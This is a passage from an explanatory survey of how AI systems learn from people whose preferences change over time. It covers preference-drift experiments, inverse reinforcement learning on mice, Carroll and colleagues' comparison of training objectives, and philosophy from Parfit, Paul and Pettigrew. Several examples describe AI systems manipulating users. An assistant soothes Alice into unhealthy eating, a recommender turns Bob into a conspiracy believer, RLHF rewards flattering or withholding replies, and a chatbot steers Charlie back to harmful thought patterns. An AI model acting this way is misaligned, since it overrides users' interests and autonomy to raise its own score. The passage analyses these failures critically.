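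### Results with simulated drift

Son and colleagues created the drift in all their experiments themselves. The simplest experiment used a small artificial task with 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The true preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33 and then stayed at their new values. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of current preferences correctly for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97. The formula for the best discount gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.94 for this task. Training on sliding windows of 10 and 33 steps reached similar accuracy but took longer. Longer windows did worse because they included conflicting answers.

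The other experiments trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one, opinions on global issues moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, while ordinary methods predicted around 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt so that the model could learn the trend made little difference.

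To test sudden change, Son and colleagues labelled the early data with one automatic judge of chatbot answers and the later data with another. They moved the switch to step 51, 66 or 81 out of 100, and varied the share of pairs on which the two judges disagreed. When the switch came late and the judges disagreed about most pairs, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate, because it gives recent comparisons more weight. After a switch at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but with $\gamma = 0.95$ they get about 65% of the total weight. In a similar experiment where the labels moved gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, NS-DPO's advantage was over 10 points.

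These gains are large, but the simulated changes were also very large. Ordinary DPO did about as well when the judges disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. Real preferences seem to move much less over short periods, judging by the kidney study of Keswani and colleagues. In the sudden version of the helpfulness-to-safety experiment, Son and colleagues also set $\gamma$ with a formula that includes the date of the switch, which a real developer would not know.

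The best argument for using NS-DPO anyway is that it matched ordinary DPO on data with no drift. A company with plenty of data can therefore use it to guard against drift with little loss in performance. It is less attractive for learning about one person from a few dozen answers, where the loss of precision is much more noticeable.

### When only some preferences change

Someone who used to want short answers and now wants long ones probably still wants them to be correct. Discounting and windows forget both preferences at the same rate, so the system has to relearn the one that didn't change. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes forgetting selectively. Its system chooses which of several chatbots' answers to show a user and receives a rating for that answer only. It tracks its certainty about each combination of user and answer features. In the standard method this certainty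 can only grow, but *PEARL* lowers it for the combination involved when a rating differs from the prediction by more than is usual for that user. The system then tries more alternatives of that kind.

They tested this on the original PRISM ratings, which cover 21 language models, after reversing some users' preferences. With a moderate amount of change, selective forgetting scored 3 to 10 points higher than windows and discounting, and 4 points higher than a system that kept learning but never experimented. A model that stopped learning before the change did worse than choosing at random (0.480 against 0.537). When preferences stayed the same, selective forgetting lowered the score very little. These results show that the method works when part of the data goes out of date. The changes were artificial, so the results don't show that people's preferences usually change only in part.

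A system that learns only about what it shows may also never find out that a user's tastes have changed. *PREFER* (2026) tests a system that summarises reviews and learns which aspects of a product each user cares about. When the simulated tastes were fixed, a version that updated after every round scored 0.40 over the last 20 rounds, compared with 0.10 for a version that never updated. When the simulated user's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another, the updating versions followed with a lag. A version that chose its material partly at random recovered better than one that did not, probably because the second had settled too early on the kind of material it showed. The runner's assistant could get stuck in the same way if it stopped suggesting swimming after she had declined twice.

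### Mice in a labyrinth

Inverse reinforcement learning has less to go on, because nobody tells the learner which of two options is better. If the reward function can be different at every moment, almost any behaviour has an explanation. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, restrict it by assuming that an animal has a few fixed goals whose importance varies:

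$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon_{k,t}$$

Each $u_k$ is a goal map, which gives every place a reward. One map might have reward only at a water spout, and another only at the nest. The weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ is how much goal $k$ matters at time $t$. It follows a random walk with small normally distributed steps $\epsilon_{k,t}$, so it changes only gradually. On a grid of 25 squares over 50 steps, a separate reward for every square and step would mean estimating 1,250 numbers, whereas two goal maps and their weights need only 150. The algorithm improves the maps while holding the weights constant, then improves the weights while holding the maps constant, and repeats until neither changes much.

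Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to recordings of mice exploring a labyrinth of 127 junctions and end points in the dark for seven hours. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could find water at one end point. From 200 of their trips, the method recovered a "water" map and a "home" map without being given the water's location. The weight on water was high when a mouse entered the maze and then fell, and after about six seconds home became more rewarding. Another ten mice were not thirsty and had no water spout. From their trips, the method recovered a "home" map and an "explore" map, which had rewards spread through much of the maze and a strongly negative reward at home. For both groups, the model predicted held-out trips much better than models with a fixed reward function did.

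This is good evidence that one fixed map of rewards cannot explain what the mice did. It is weaker evidence against fixed preferences, because a mouse's reward function could stay the same but depend on thirst and tiredness, which the model leaves out of the state. The mouse would then only appear to change its goals, like the person who does not want a second breakfast.

The data also had a repetitive structure that human lives usually lack. The weights depend on the time since a trip began and are the same for every trip, so the method can average over 200 repetitions of the same rise and fall. Ashwood and colleagues selected similar trips for this purpose, and they say the method needs over a hundred. The runner's assistant could use it to learn how her goals vary over a typical week, because it has many weeks to compare, but not how they change when she takes up painting, which happens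 only once.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, object to the random walk because other experiments suggest that animals switch abruptly between strategies. In their model, an animal has a few separate reward functions and pursues one at a time. A small neural network with a memory estimates which one is active from what has happened so far, so it can represent switches that depend on accumulated experience. In a simulation, an agent became more likely to give up on its goal each time it met a barrier, and the network's estimates closely followed this hidden frustration.

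Sheng and colleagues found three goals in the data from the thirsty mice and identified them as water, home and exploration. Their model predicted unseen behaviour better than an earlier switching model, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73. They did not include the random-walk model in that comparison, so the results don't show whether the goals of mice change gradually or suddenly.

### Finding a small number of switches

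A designer who expects rare, sudden changes can look for the reward functions that explain the behaviour with the fewest switches. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact method that works backwards from the end of the record, checking whether a single reward function can explain longer and longer stretches of behaviour. When none can, it marks a switch and begins a new stretch. They prove that no other explanation has fewer switches and that the calculation stays manageable for large problems.

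The proof assumes that the observer knows exactly how likely each action is in every state at every time. With real records, the observer has to estimate these probabilities, which takes an enormous amount of data. Shehab and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid of 25 squares whose reward function switched five times in 50 steps. The method found all five switches from 8 million recorded runs, but an average of only 3.5 from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. It missed switches partly because they required very high confidence before accepting one. All the errors were missed switches, so if the method finds no change in someone's goals, there may just be too little data to detect one.

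They also developed a version for gradually changing weights that doesn't assume a random walk, and tested its reward functions on altered versions of the grid. It predicted behaviour on two altered grids better than Ashwood and colleagues' method, though it also had far more data. On one of those grids, Ashwood and colleagues' method did worse than a model with a fixed reward function, though the fixed model had the advantage of being given the true goal maps. A model with a changing reward function can therefore fit past behaviour well and still predict behaviour in new circumstances less accurately than a model with a fixed one.

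The two approaches also differ in whether they assume the agent anticipates changes in its rewards. Ashwood and colleagues model a mouse that plans as if its present goals will last, whereas the agent in Shehab and colleagues' model knows in advance how its reward function will change and plans for it. People are probably somewhere in between. Someone who expects to want children in ten years may buy a larger house now, and a learner that assumes she plans only for her present goals will wrongly infer that she wants the extra space now.

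### Learning at a constant rate

All of these methods fit a stored record. A system that learns continuously can instead adjust its estimate a little after each observation, and the size of the adjustment then determines how fast it forgets. Let $m$ be the current estimate and $y$ the newest observation, and update by

$$m \leftarrow m + \mu\,(y - m)$$

If the step size $\mu$ shrinks as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, $m$ is the plain average of all observations so far, and new observations eventually have little effect. With a constant $\mu$, each observation's weight is multiplied by $1-\mu$ at every update. A constant step of 0.3 per period is therefore the same as discounting with $\gamma = 0.7$ in the ten-period example, once there is enough history that the starting estimate no longer matters.

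Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, use a constant step for this reason in an algorithm that estimates a reward function by watching other algorithms try to maximise it. They suppose that the reward function jumps at random among a few possibilities, unknown to the observer. A later account, by Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out what the observer learns in three cases, when the step size is very small:

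- If the reward function changes much more slowly than the observer learns, the observer can treat it as fixed.
- If both change at about the same rate, the estimate follows the jumps, with random error.
- If the reward function changes much faster, the observer learns an average of the possibilities, weighted by how often each one applies.

The mathematics concerns software whose successive adjustments the observer can see. People don't reveal their preferences in this form, but the third case is still a useful warning. The runner may want hard training when she is rested and gentle walks when she is tired. If so, an assistant that adjusts over several months will learn to suggest moderate runs, which she may never want.

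### Following every kind of change

The runner used to choose running over painting on 80% of mornings and now does so on 20%. She may have discovered that she loves painting. She may have believed a false article about knees that the assistant didn't check for. Or the assistant may have caused the change by showing her a painting class every morning when the alarm rang. If the choices and dates are the same, every method in this section will fit the same new preference in all three cases, because none of them uses information about whether a change was an improvement, a mistake or caused by the system.

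In the third case, learning faster makes things worse. The assistant shows her the painting class, she runs a little less, and it infers that she prefers painting and shows her more classes. A learner that still gave full weight to her years of running would be slower to draw that conclusion. This slowness is an advantage of the fixed-preference assumption here, but it would be a drawback if she had simply found something she liked better.

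Son and colleagues point out that a designer could also train a system on the preferences people had at any chosen date, by discounting comparisons made before and after it. The assistant could serve the woman's preferences from last spring, when she set the alarm, as easily as her preferences today, when she ignores it. The designer has to decide which to serve ("Choosing which of a person's successive preferences to serve").

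## Choosing which of a person's successive preferences to serve

Alice told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later ordered some anyway. Carroll and colleagues extend her story by supposing that developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and that it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, she settles into eating unhealthy food, and she ends up content and approves of what it did. This outcome would have horrified the Alice who gave the first instruction. More data would not settle whether the assistant served her well, because what she wanted at each time is already known.

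### A decision model in which rewards change

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a Dynamic Reward MDP, which has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

$S$ and $A$ are the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but the AI system now takes the actions. $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes everything about her at a given time that affects how she evaluates outcomes, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ describes how an action changes both the world and the person. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can score any step, including steps that occur while she is in a different cognitive state.

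A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it gets the highest expected total when $R_\theta$ scores all $H$ steps:

$$\pi^*_\theta \in \arg\max_\pi E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

If one policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach, it is the natural choice. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. They assume that the designer knows all the reward functions and how they change, so the ambiguity doesn't come from ignorance about the person.

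Their main example is Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer by the next step, and he goes back to his natural state if the system stops. Natural Bob gives −100 to every step on which the system shows him this content, even steps on which he would be a believer. Believing Bob gives +100 to every such step, even those on which he would not yet believe. To keep the sums simple, let both give 0 to a step on which the system does nothing. (In the original, natural Bob gives inaction +10 and believing Bob gives it −100, which doesn't change any of the choices below.)

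Over ten steps, showing him the content every time scores as follows:

| Whose evaluation counts | First step | Other nine steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 | +900 | +800 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −900 | −1000 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +900 | +1000 |

Inaction scores 0 in every row, so the system should influence Bob by two of these standards and leave him alone by the other.

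### Why a larger state does not settle it

Adding hunger to the model's state explains, with a fixed reward function, why someone who has just had breakfast doesn't want another. A designer might treat Bob the same way, adding his cognitive state to the ordinary state and using one reward function, $R(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$.

The designer still has to decide whether this function gives the step on which Bob becomes a believer the −100 of the Bob who enters the step or the +100 of the Bob who leaves it. Carroll and colleagues think the most straightforward reading uses $\theta_t$, the cognitive state at the start of each step. But that amounts to choosing the first row of the table, and nothing in the larger state justifies that choice. They also prove that an ordinary MDP can reproduce any rule for scoring whole histories if its state includes the history so far, so using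 an ordinary MDP doesn't settle which rule to choose.

Hunger is an easier case than Bob's. Whether she is hungry or full, the woman can support the same policy of having breakfast when she is hungry and skipping it when she is full, whereas natural Bob and believing Bob disagree about the same steps.

### Letting each moment judge itself

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each with a different rule for deciding whose evaluation counts. They match these objectives only loosely to existing training methods, because developers usually pool feedback from many people at many times. In the formulas, $R_\theta(t)$ means the score that $R_\theta$ gives to step $t$.

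The real-time objective scores each step by the cognitive state the person is in at that step:

$$\max_\pi E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(t)\Big]$$

The intuition is that each moment should be judged by the preferences the person has at that moment. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks or viewing over a long period work roughly like this, since every click comes from the user as they are when they click. In Bob's case, the first step lowers the total reward by 100, the second makes up the loss, and every later step adds more, so the system makes him a believer.

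Maximizing this objective can even mean acting against the wishes of a person who never changes her mind about what the system should do. In another of their examples, she scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in her first cognitive state, and 25 and 20 in her second, so she prefers inaction by 5 points in both. Influence moves her to the second state and inaction moves her back to the first. Starting in the first state, ten steps of inaction total 50 in real time, while nine steps of influence followed by one of inaction total 185, because she scores both actions higher in the second state.

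A defender who says that she really is happier there must assume that a score of 20 in one cognitive state means more than a score of 5 in another, but people's reported scores may not be comparable in this way. If natural Bob had reported −1000 instead of −100, the ten-step total would be −100 and the system would leave him alone. Over twenty steps, the total would be +900 and the system would again choose to influence him. A believing Bob who knew how the scores were used could also report higher scores.

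The myopic objective looks only one step ahead. At each step, the system chooses the action that maximises

$$E[R_{\theta_t}(t)]$$

Intuitively, a system that optimizes only immediate reward has no incentive to change a person now for a reward later. Most recommender systems in use work roughly this way, as does standard chatbot training if each whole reply counts as a step. The objective protects natural Bob, because the first conspiracy video lowers the immediate reward by 100 and later gains don't count. It fails with clickbait, because a reader who trusts a site gives a misleading headline a higher immediate score than ordinary news and loses that trust afterwards. A longer horizon would account for this loss of trust but could also reward other kinds of influence ("Measuring and limiting a system's own effect on preferences").

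### Judging by the last self or the first

The final-reward objective lets the person at the end judge everything:

$$\max_\pi E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(t)\Big]$$

The argument for this objective is that people often understand an experience better in hindsight. RLHF resembles it if each word or word fragment of a reply counts as a step, because annotators judge a reply in the cognitive state they are in after reading it. A reply can therefore score higher if it flatters them or hides information. This objective protects Bob even less than the real-time one does. Even a single act by the system scores +100, because Bob is already a believer when he judges it.

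Hindsight can be a poor guide even without manipulation. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel and will regret either choice. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above the level of the book, and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it.

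The initial-reward objective gives the decision to the person at the start:

$$\max_\pi E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(t)\Big]$$

Serving a person's initial preferences resembles inverse reinforcement learning and other methods that learn a reward function once and then optimise it over a long period. The intuition is that a system has no incentive to change someone's preferences if later preferences don't affect its score. This works for natural Bob. But if he is already a believer when the designer learns his reward function, the system will keep him a believer ("Testing whether a system locks in views that people would later reject").

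Carroll and colleagues show that the intuition itself is wrong, using a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In it, a man also called Derek longs to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He will not become one on his own, but his assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. Under the initial-reward objective, the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because only his evaluation from before he became a poet counts. Although the objective ignores changes in his preferences, following it causes one that makes him miserable.

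Under final reward, the best policy for Derek is even stranger, because the assistant pushes him into poetry at every step except the last. Once the pushing stops, he longs to be a poet again, so he ends up approving of the years that he hated at the time.

### Looking for a better judge

Suppose Charlie talks to a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage them, even if he would soon have begun to question them himself. The natural-shifts objective tries to leave room for such growth. It scores each step by the cognitive states he would probably have been in at that time under the inaction baseline, that is, if the system had done nothing:

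$$\max_\pi E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{noop})\, R_\theta(t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{noop}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Carroll and three colleagues had used a similar objective in earlier work on recommender systems. The objective protects natural Bob, who would have stayed as he was. It fails Derek, who would have gone on longing to be a poet without the assistant, so it still favours pushing him. It also does little for a Charlie who would never have questioned his thinking on his own, because it counts only the evaluations of versions of him who don't want to change.

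A designer who is convinced that one cognitive state $\theta^*$ judges best can use the privileged-reward objective:

$$\max_\pi E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(t)\Big]$$

Methods that try to remove biases from people's choices work this way, including the learner that inferred a preference for a vegetarian café from someone who stopped for donuts on the way there. Other proposals use the preferences people would have under ideal conditions (see "Using what people endorse on reflection"). Choosing natural Bob's evaluation gives a good result for Bob, but choosing the longing Derek's evaluation makes Derek miserable. How good the objective is depends on the choice of $\theta^*$, and the model doesn't help with that choice.

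### Requiring no influence or no objection

Carroll and colleagues propose the last two objectives themselves. Constrained real-time reward adds up the scores of each moment but allows only policies that leave the person's development unchanged:

$$\max_\pi E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{noop})$$

The symbol $\xi^\theta$ stands for the whole sequence of her cognitive states. If influence is impossible, the main objection to real-time reward no longer applies. The system leaves both Bob and Derek alone, but it also can't help anyone change. Because cognitive states include beliefs, the runner's assistant could not tell her that the article about knees was false if she would otherwise have kept believing it, and a tutoring system could hardly teach.

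ParetoUD allows influence as long as no version of the person would object. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total of a policy when $R_\theta$ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{noop}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Among these policies, ParetoUD selects a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other scores at least as well on every evaluation and better on at least one. Each version of the person compares only her own scores, so the designer doesn't need to put different versions' scores on a common scale. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal satisfies individual rationality if nobody would be better off staying out of it. No existing training method works this way.

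The objective can allow the system to help. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they entered, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

Such agreement is rare. By natural Bob's evaluation, a policy that shows him conspiracy theories $k$ times scores $-100k$, so the only acceptable $k$ is zero. The unhappy poet's evaluation likewise rules out pushing Derek. A policy fails if it scores worse than inaction under the preferences of any cognitive state that the system could bring about, even one the person never enters. A system that can change people in more ways is therefore likely to have more of its policies ruled out. Inaction always passes because the test compares it with itself, even if the person would suffer from being left alone.

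### One model, two verdicts

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave this example exactly the same numbers as Bob's. They also worked out what each objective would do in their examples:

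| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence | Leave alone | News, then clickbait on the last step | Nudge |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait while the reader trusts the site | Leave alone |
| Final | Influence | Push, then stop on the last step | News | Nudge |
| Initial | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave alone |
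| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen state | Depends on the chosen state | Depends on the chosen state | Depends on the chosen state |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

(Bob, Derek and the reader start in their natural states and Diana starts tired.)

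Many people will want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. No general formula can do both, because the two problems are mathematically identical. The privileged objective can do both, but only if the designer picks a different kind of self for Bob than for Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a right answer for each person, the model's structure may not be enough to find it.

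One could object that the model leaves out the facts that matter: conspiracy theories are mostly false, exercise is good for people, and Diana presumably chose to install a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that designers could ever collect all the relevant facts and express them as rewards. They also list a related limitation: people in their model can't directly score a change from one cognitive state to another. Natural Bob can object to the videos but not to the way they would change him. Addressing this limitation is probably the most promising way to improve the model, since the two cases differ largely in how the change comes about.

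### Parfit on desires that have lapsed

Philosophers debated changing preferences well before recommender systems existed. Parfit argues against the Self-interest Theory, which holds that a rational person gives equal weight to all parts of her life. Its defenders can say that the timing of a desire doesn't matter. Parfit replies that past desires would then count too.

Parfit imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are for Venice to be saved and for him to help save it. He pays regularly into a fund for the city. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring. If timing is irrelevant and long-held desires count for more, his past desires may outweigh everything he wants now or will want in the few years he has left. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, although he has no desire to continue and never will again. Parfit expects the theory's defenders to find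 this embarrassing. But if they say that he can ignore a desire because it is past, they need to explain why he can't ignore a future desire because he doesn't have it yet.

Some lapsed desires are easy to set aside. A person may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. Parfit calls such a desire conditional on its own persistence. Other desires lapse because the person has changed her mind about what is worth wanting. In an example Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man who values risk and spontaneity expects to value security and status in twenty years. Under the Self-interest Theory, he should give those future values equal weight, even if he now thinks them worthless. Parfit calls this "clearly irrational" and sides with the rival Present-aim Theory, concluding that when desires rest on values or ideals, people should act on the values or ideals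 they hold now.

Parfit, the original would-be poet, fits neither description. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he most wanted to be a poet, and this desire did not depend on whether he would still have it later. He lost it without deciding that poetry mattered any less. Few people would say that his past desire gave him a strong reason to write poems after he lost it.

Parfit takes seriously the objection that it is arrogant to assume one's present values are the right ones. But he replies that if he should doubt his present values because he might be wrong, he should also give weight to the values of other people who are as likely to be right. The possibility of error is therefore not a reason to count all of his own values, including past and future ones, but nobody else's.

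Carroll and colleagues compare the Present-aim Theory to the initial-reward objective, perhaps with a system in mind that replans at every step using the person's current evaluation. Such a system would push Derek into poetry whenever he longed for it and release him whenever he hated it, so he would go back and forth indefinitely. It would also serve Bob's preferences as a believer as soon as he became one. Parfit allows that a change of values can be a corruption, in which case the earlier values deserve more weight, but only a person who recognises the corruption can act on this, and Bob doesn't recognise it once he is a believer.

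These arguments concern people deciding for themselves, whereas an assistant acts for someone else. Parfit says that when we work out what would be best for another person, we should not give extra weight to what they want now. Overriding their present wishes may still be wrong, because it infringes their autonomy. An assistant could accept both points, judging that running would be better for the woman over her whole life but still cancelling the alarm when she asks.

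### Paul on choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about decisions such as whether to become a parent. Paul calls an experience "personally transformative" if it changes a person's values, as Pettigrew explains in a later paper on nudges. Under standard decision theory, people should choose according to their values, but in these decisions the choice determines which values they will have. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul argues that there is no rational basis for such decisions. Paul also holds that people can't know how much they will value such an experience until they have had it.

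Pettigrew replies to this second point by treating future values as one more thing to be uncertain about. He has seen some of his friends come to value time with their child above time with friends after becoming parents, so he can estimate how likely he is to change in the same way. Paul answers that someone who decides this way relies on facts about other people instead of her own understanding of what her life would be like. Paul's worry is more pressing for an assistant with records of thousands of users, which could make such predictions more accurately than any friend could. It seems better for the assistant to tell the user what happened to people like her than to act on its prediction.

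Paul and Cass Sunstein also discussed a test that counts a nudge as legitimate if the people nudged judge themselves better off. They pointed out that a nudge can pass this test by changing people's values. Pettigrew gives an example of how little later approval can prove. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she prefers having it to any other. Her approval would be sincere, but it is no reason to conceive now.

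According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew's own test for nudges requires people to approve of a nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this test to long sequences of actions. Both tests have the weakness of ruling out a nudge that someone resents at first but is later grateful for, like Diana's.

### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Pettigrew spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short summary of his argument, he proposes that a person facing such a choice should think of herself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The collective chooses by a weighted average. If $P(s \mid a)$ is her present probability for state $s$ given action $a$, and $U_{s,i}(a)$ is how much her self at time $i$ values the result, the value of the action is

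$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(a)$$

where the weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 in each state. Only values need averaging. All her selves want true beliefs, so her present beliefs, if they take account of all her evidence, serve every one of them. Their values have no such common aim, and a self whose values she ignored would have a complaint.

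This answers Paul directly, because the collective has a standpoint from which to choose even when its members disagree. Carroll and colleagues consider it a significant step forward but report that Paul was not convinced.

The result depends on the weights. If natural Bob has weight $\alpha$ and believing Bob has the rest, ten steps of influence are worth $-1000\alpha + 1000(1-\alpha)$, which is positive whenever natural Bob has less than half the weight. Weighting the ten moments equally gives natural Bob only one tenth, since he exists for one step out of ten. The total is then +800, the same as under real-time reward. Equal weighting therefore lets a system raise the total by creating selves who value its influence. Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to setting the weights, including how much past selves should count and whether distant future ones should count for less. Carroll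 and colleagues object that if a person reconsiders the weights at every decision, even reasonable choices can lead to inconsistent plans. They also question whether weights and values are separate, since natural Bob's −100 already includes his opinion of becoming a happy believer.

Pettigrew also discusses a problem with averaging values, using the example of two friends, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Both value staying at home at 0. Maura would value a biopic at 3 and a political drama at −5, while Noni's values are the reverse. Each is 75% confident that the film is the kind she likes, so each expects a value of 1 and wants to go. But if they average their values for each kind of film, the result is −1 either way, and they should stay at home. The decision therefore depends on how finely they describe the possibilities. Pettigrew shows that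 his rule for a single person can have the same problem, but maintains that it can be solved. Part of his defence is that the alternatives do worse. Maura and Noni agree only because each expects a different kind of film, so a method that respected their agreement would be respecting something superficial.

The same point applies to ParetoUD. A person's successive selves may all approve of a policy because they have contradictory beliefs about what it will do, and their unanimity is then a weak reason to adopt it.

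### Acceptable without being optimal

Carroll and colleagues suspect that there may be no definitive standard of what is optimal for a person whose preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without one. For example, a good friend can tell that Bob is better off without the videos without having a theory of changing preferences. They compare the situation to voting, since societies hold elections even though theorists have proved that no method of combining people's preferences meets every reasonable condition.

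On this view, the designer has to balance two risks. A system that acts only where all of a person's selves agree will often do nothing when it could have helped, while one that judges which influence is acceptable will sometimes be wrong. The comparison with friends is only partly encouraging, because a friend makes these judgements one at a time and can see how they turn out, whereas a company may apply the same objective to millions of people whose circumstances it doesn't know.

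The runner's assistant can avoid much of the difficulty by choosing actions that few of her selves would object to. It can cancel the morning alarm without deleting her training plan, and mention an evening run that leaves the mornings free for painting. When she next asks it to hold her to a goal, it can ask whether she wants it to persist if she later loses interest. Alice answered that question when she told her assistant to refuse any future request, but most people who set an alarm haven't said what they would want.

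## Testing whether a system locks in views that people would later reject

Alice asked her assistant to hold her to an old goal, but a system can also do this to people who never asked. Lock-in is the entrenchment of a preference or belief, in a person or a population, so that later correction becomes unlikely. Someone who has held the same view for ten years isn't necessarily locked in, because she may have good reasons for it and might drop it if those reasons no longer held. Carroll and colleagues describe a locked-in person as "unnaturally kept" with one reward function while using an AI system. A tester therefore has to compare what happens with the system to what would have happened without it, because unchanged answers alone are weak evidence of lock-in.

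### Holding one person to an old view

Charlie's therapy chatbot, which encourages the unhealthy patterns of thought he endorsed at first, could lock him into them without anyone intending it. The developer fits a reward model to his initial preferences, then trains the chatbot on simulated conversations to maximize its score from that model. Suppose that in his fifth real conversation he begins to wonder whether these thoughts do him any good. The reward model still scores replies as he would have scored them at the start, and helping him explore the doubt adds nothing to the score. The chatbot will steer him back to the old pattern if doing so leads to more of the replies he used to like.

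The same problem is starker in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues take the version in which he is already a believer when the designer learns his reward function, and add a small chance that he stops believing for some unrelated reason. The best policy under the learned reward function is then to show him more videos until he believes again, even though he now wants the videos to stop. This is worse than failing to detect a change, because the system reverses one that has already happened.

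### Why retraining may not help

A designer could relearn the reward function from time to time. Carroll and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because a person who is locked in may say again that they want to stay as they are.

Suppose the system shows Bob a video at every step, and each video leaves him a believer with probability 95% and in his natural state with probability 5%. Every ten steps, the designer asks Bob for his current evaluation and retrains the system on it. When Bob is a believer, he wants the videos, so the system continues. On average, it takes 20 rounds of retraining, or 200 steps, before the designer asks him while he is in his natural state. If the designer instead pools all of Bob's ratings since the last round, the system will almost never stop showing him videos, because about 95% of the ratings are +100 and the rest are −100, which gives an average of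 about +90.

A person's answer can depend on when the designer asks. In the original example, Bob returns to his natural state after a single step without videos. A designer who switched the system off for one step before asking would learn that he doesn't want them, and the retrained system would no longer show him any. Real people probably take longer to recover from months of such content, and some may never recover, so it is hard to know how long a pause should last. A pause can also undo good influence. If a chatbot has helped someone overcome a phobia and he relapses while it is off, his answer during the pause isn't obviously the one to trust.

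Retraining can also fail even if the system hasn't persuaded anyone. If the runner's assistant only suggests runs, she will have little to compare running with when it next asks what she enjoys.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Many people can also become locked into views together. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who learn from a language model while it learns from them.

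In their model, $N-1$ people and one language model estimate an unknown quantity, such as how much running harms the knees. Everyone makes a new, noisy observation at each step. A person's private estimate is the average of their own observations, and its precision $p$ (one divided by the variance, a measure of confidence) grows by the same amount each time. But people also take account of what the language model reports, and it takes account of what they report. Their combined precision $q$ therefore follows

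$$q^{\text{person}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2\, q^{\text{AI}}_t, \qquad q^{\text{AI}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_1 \sum_{\text{people}} q^{\text{person}}_t$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the weight the language model gives to each person's report, and $\lambda_2$ is the weight each person gives to the language model's report. A weight of 1 counts the stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 counts a tenth of it.

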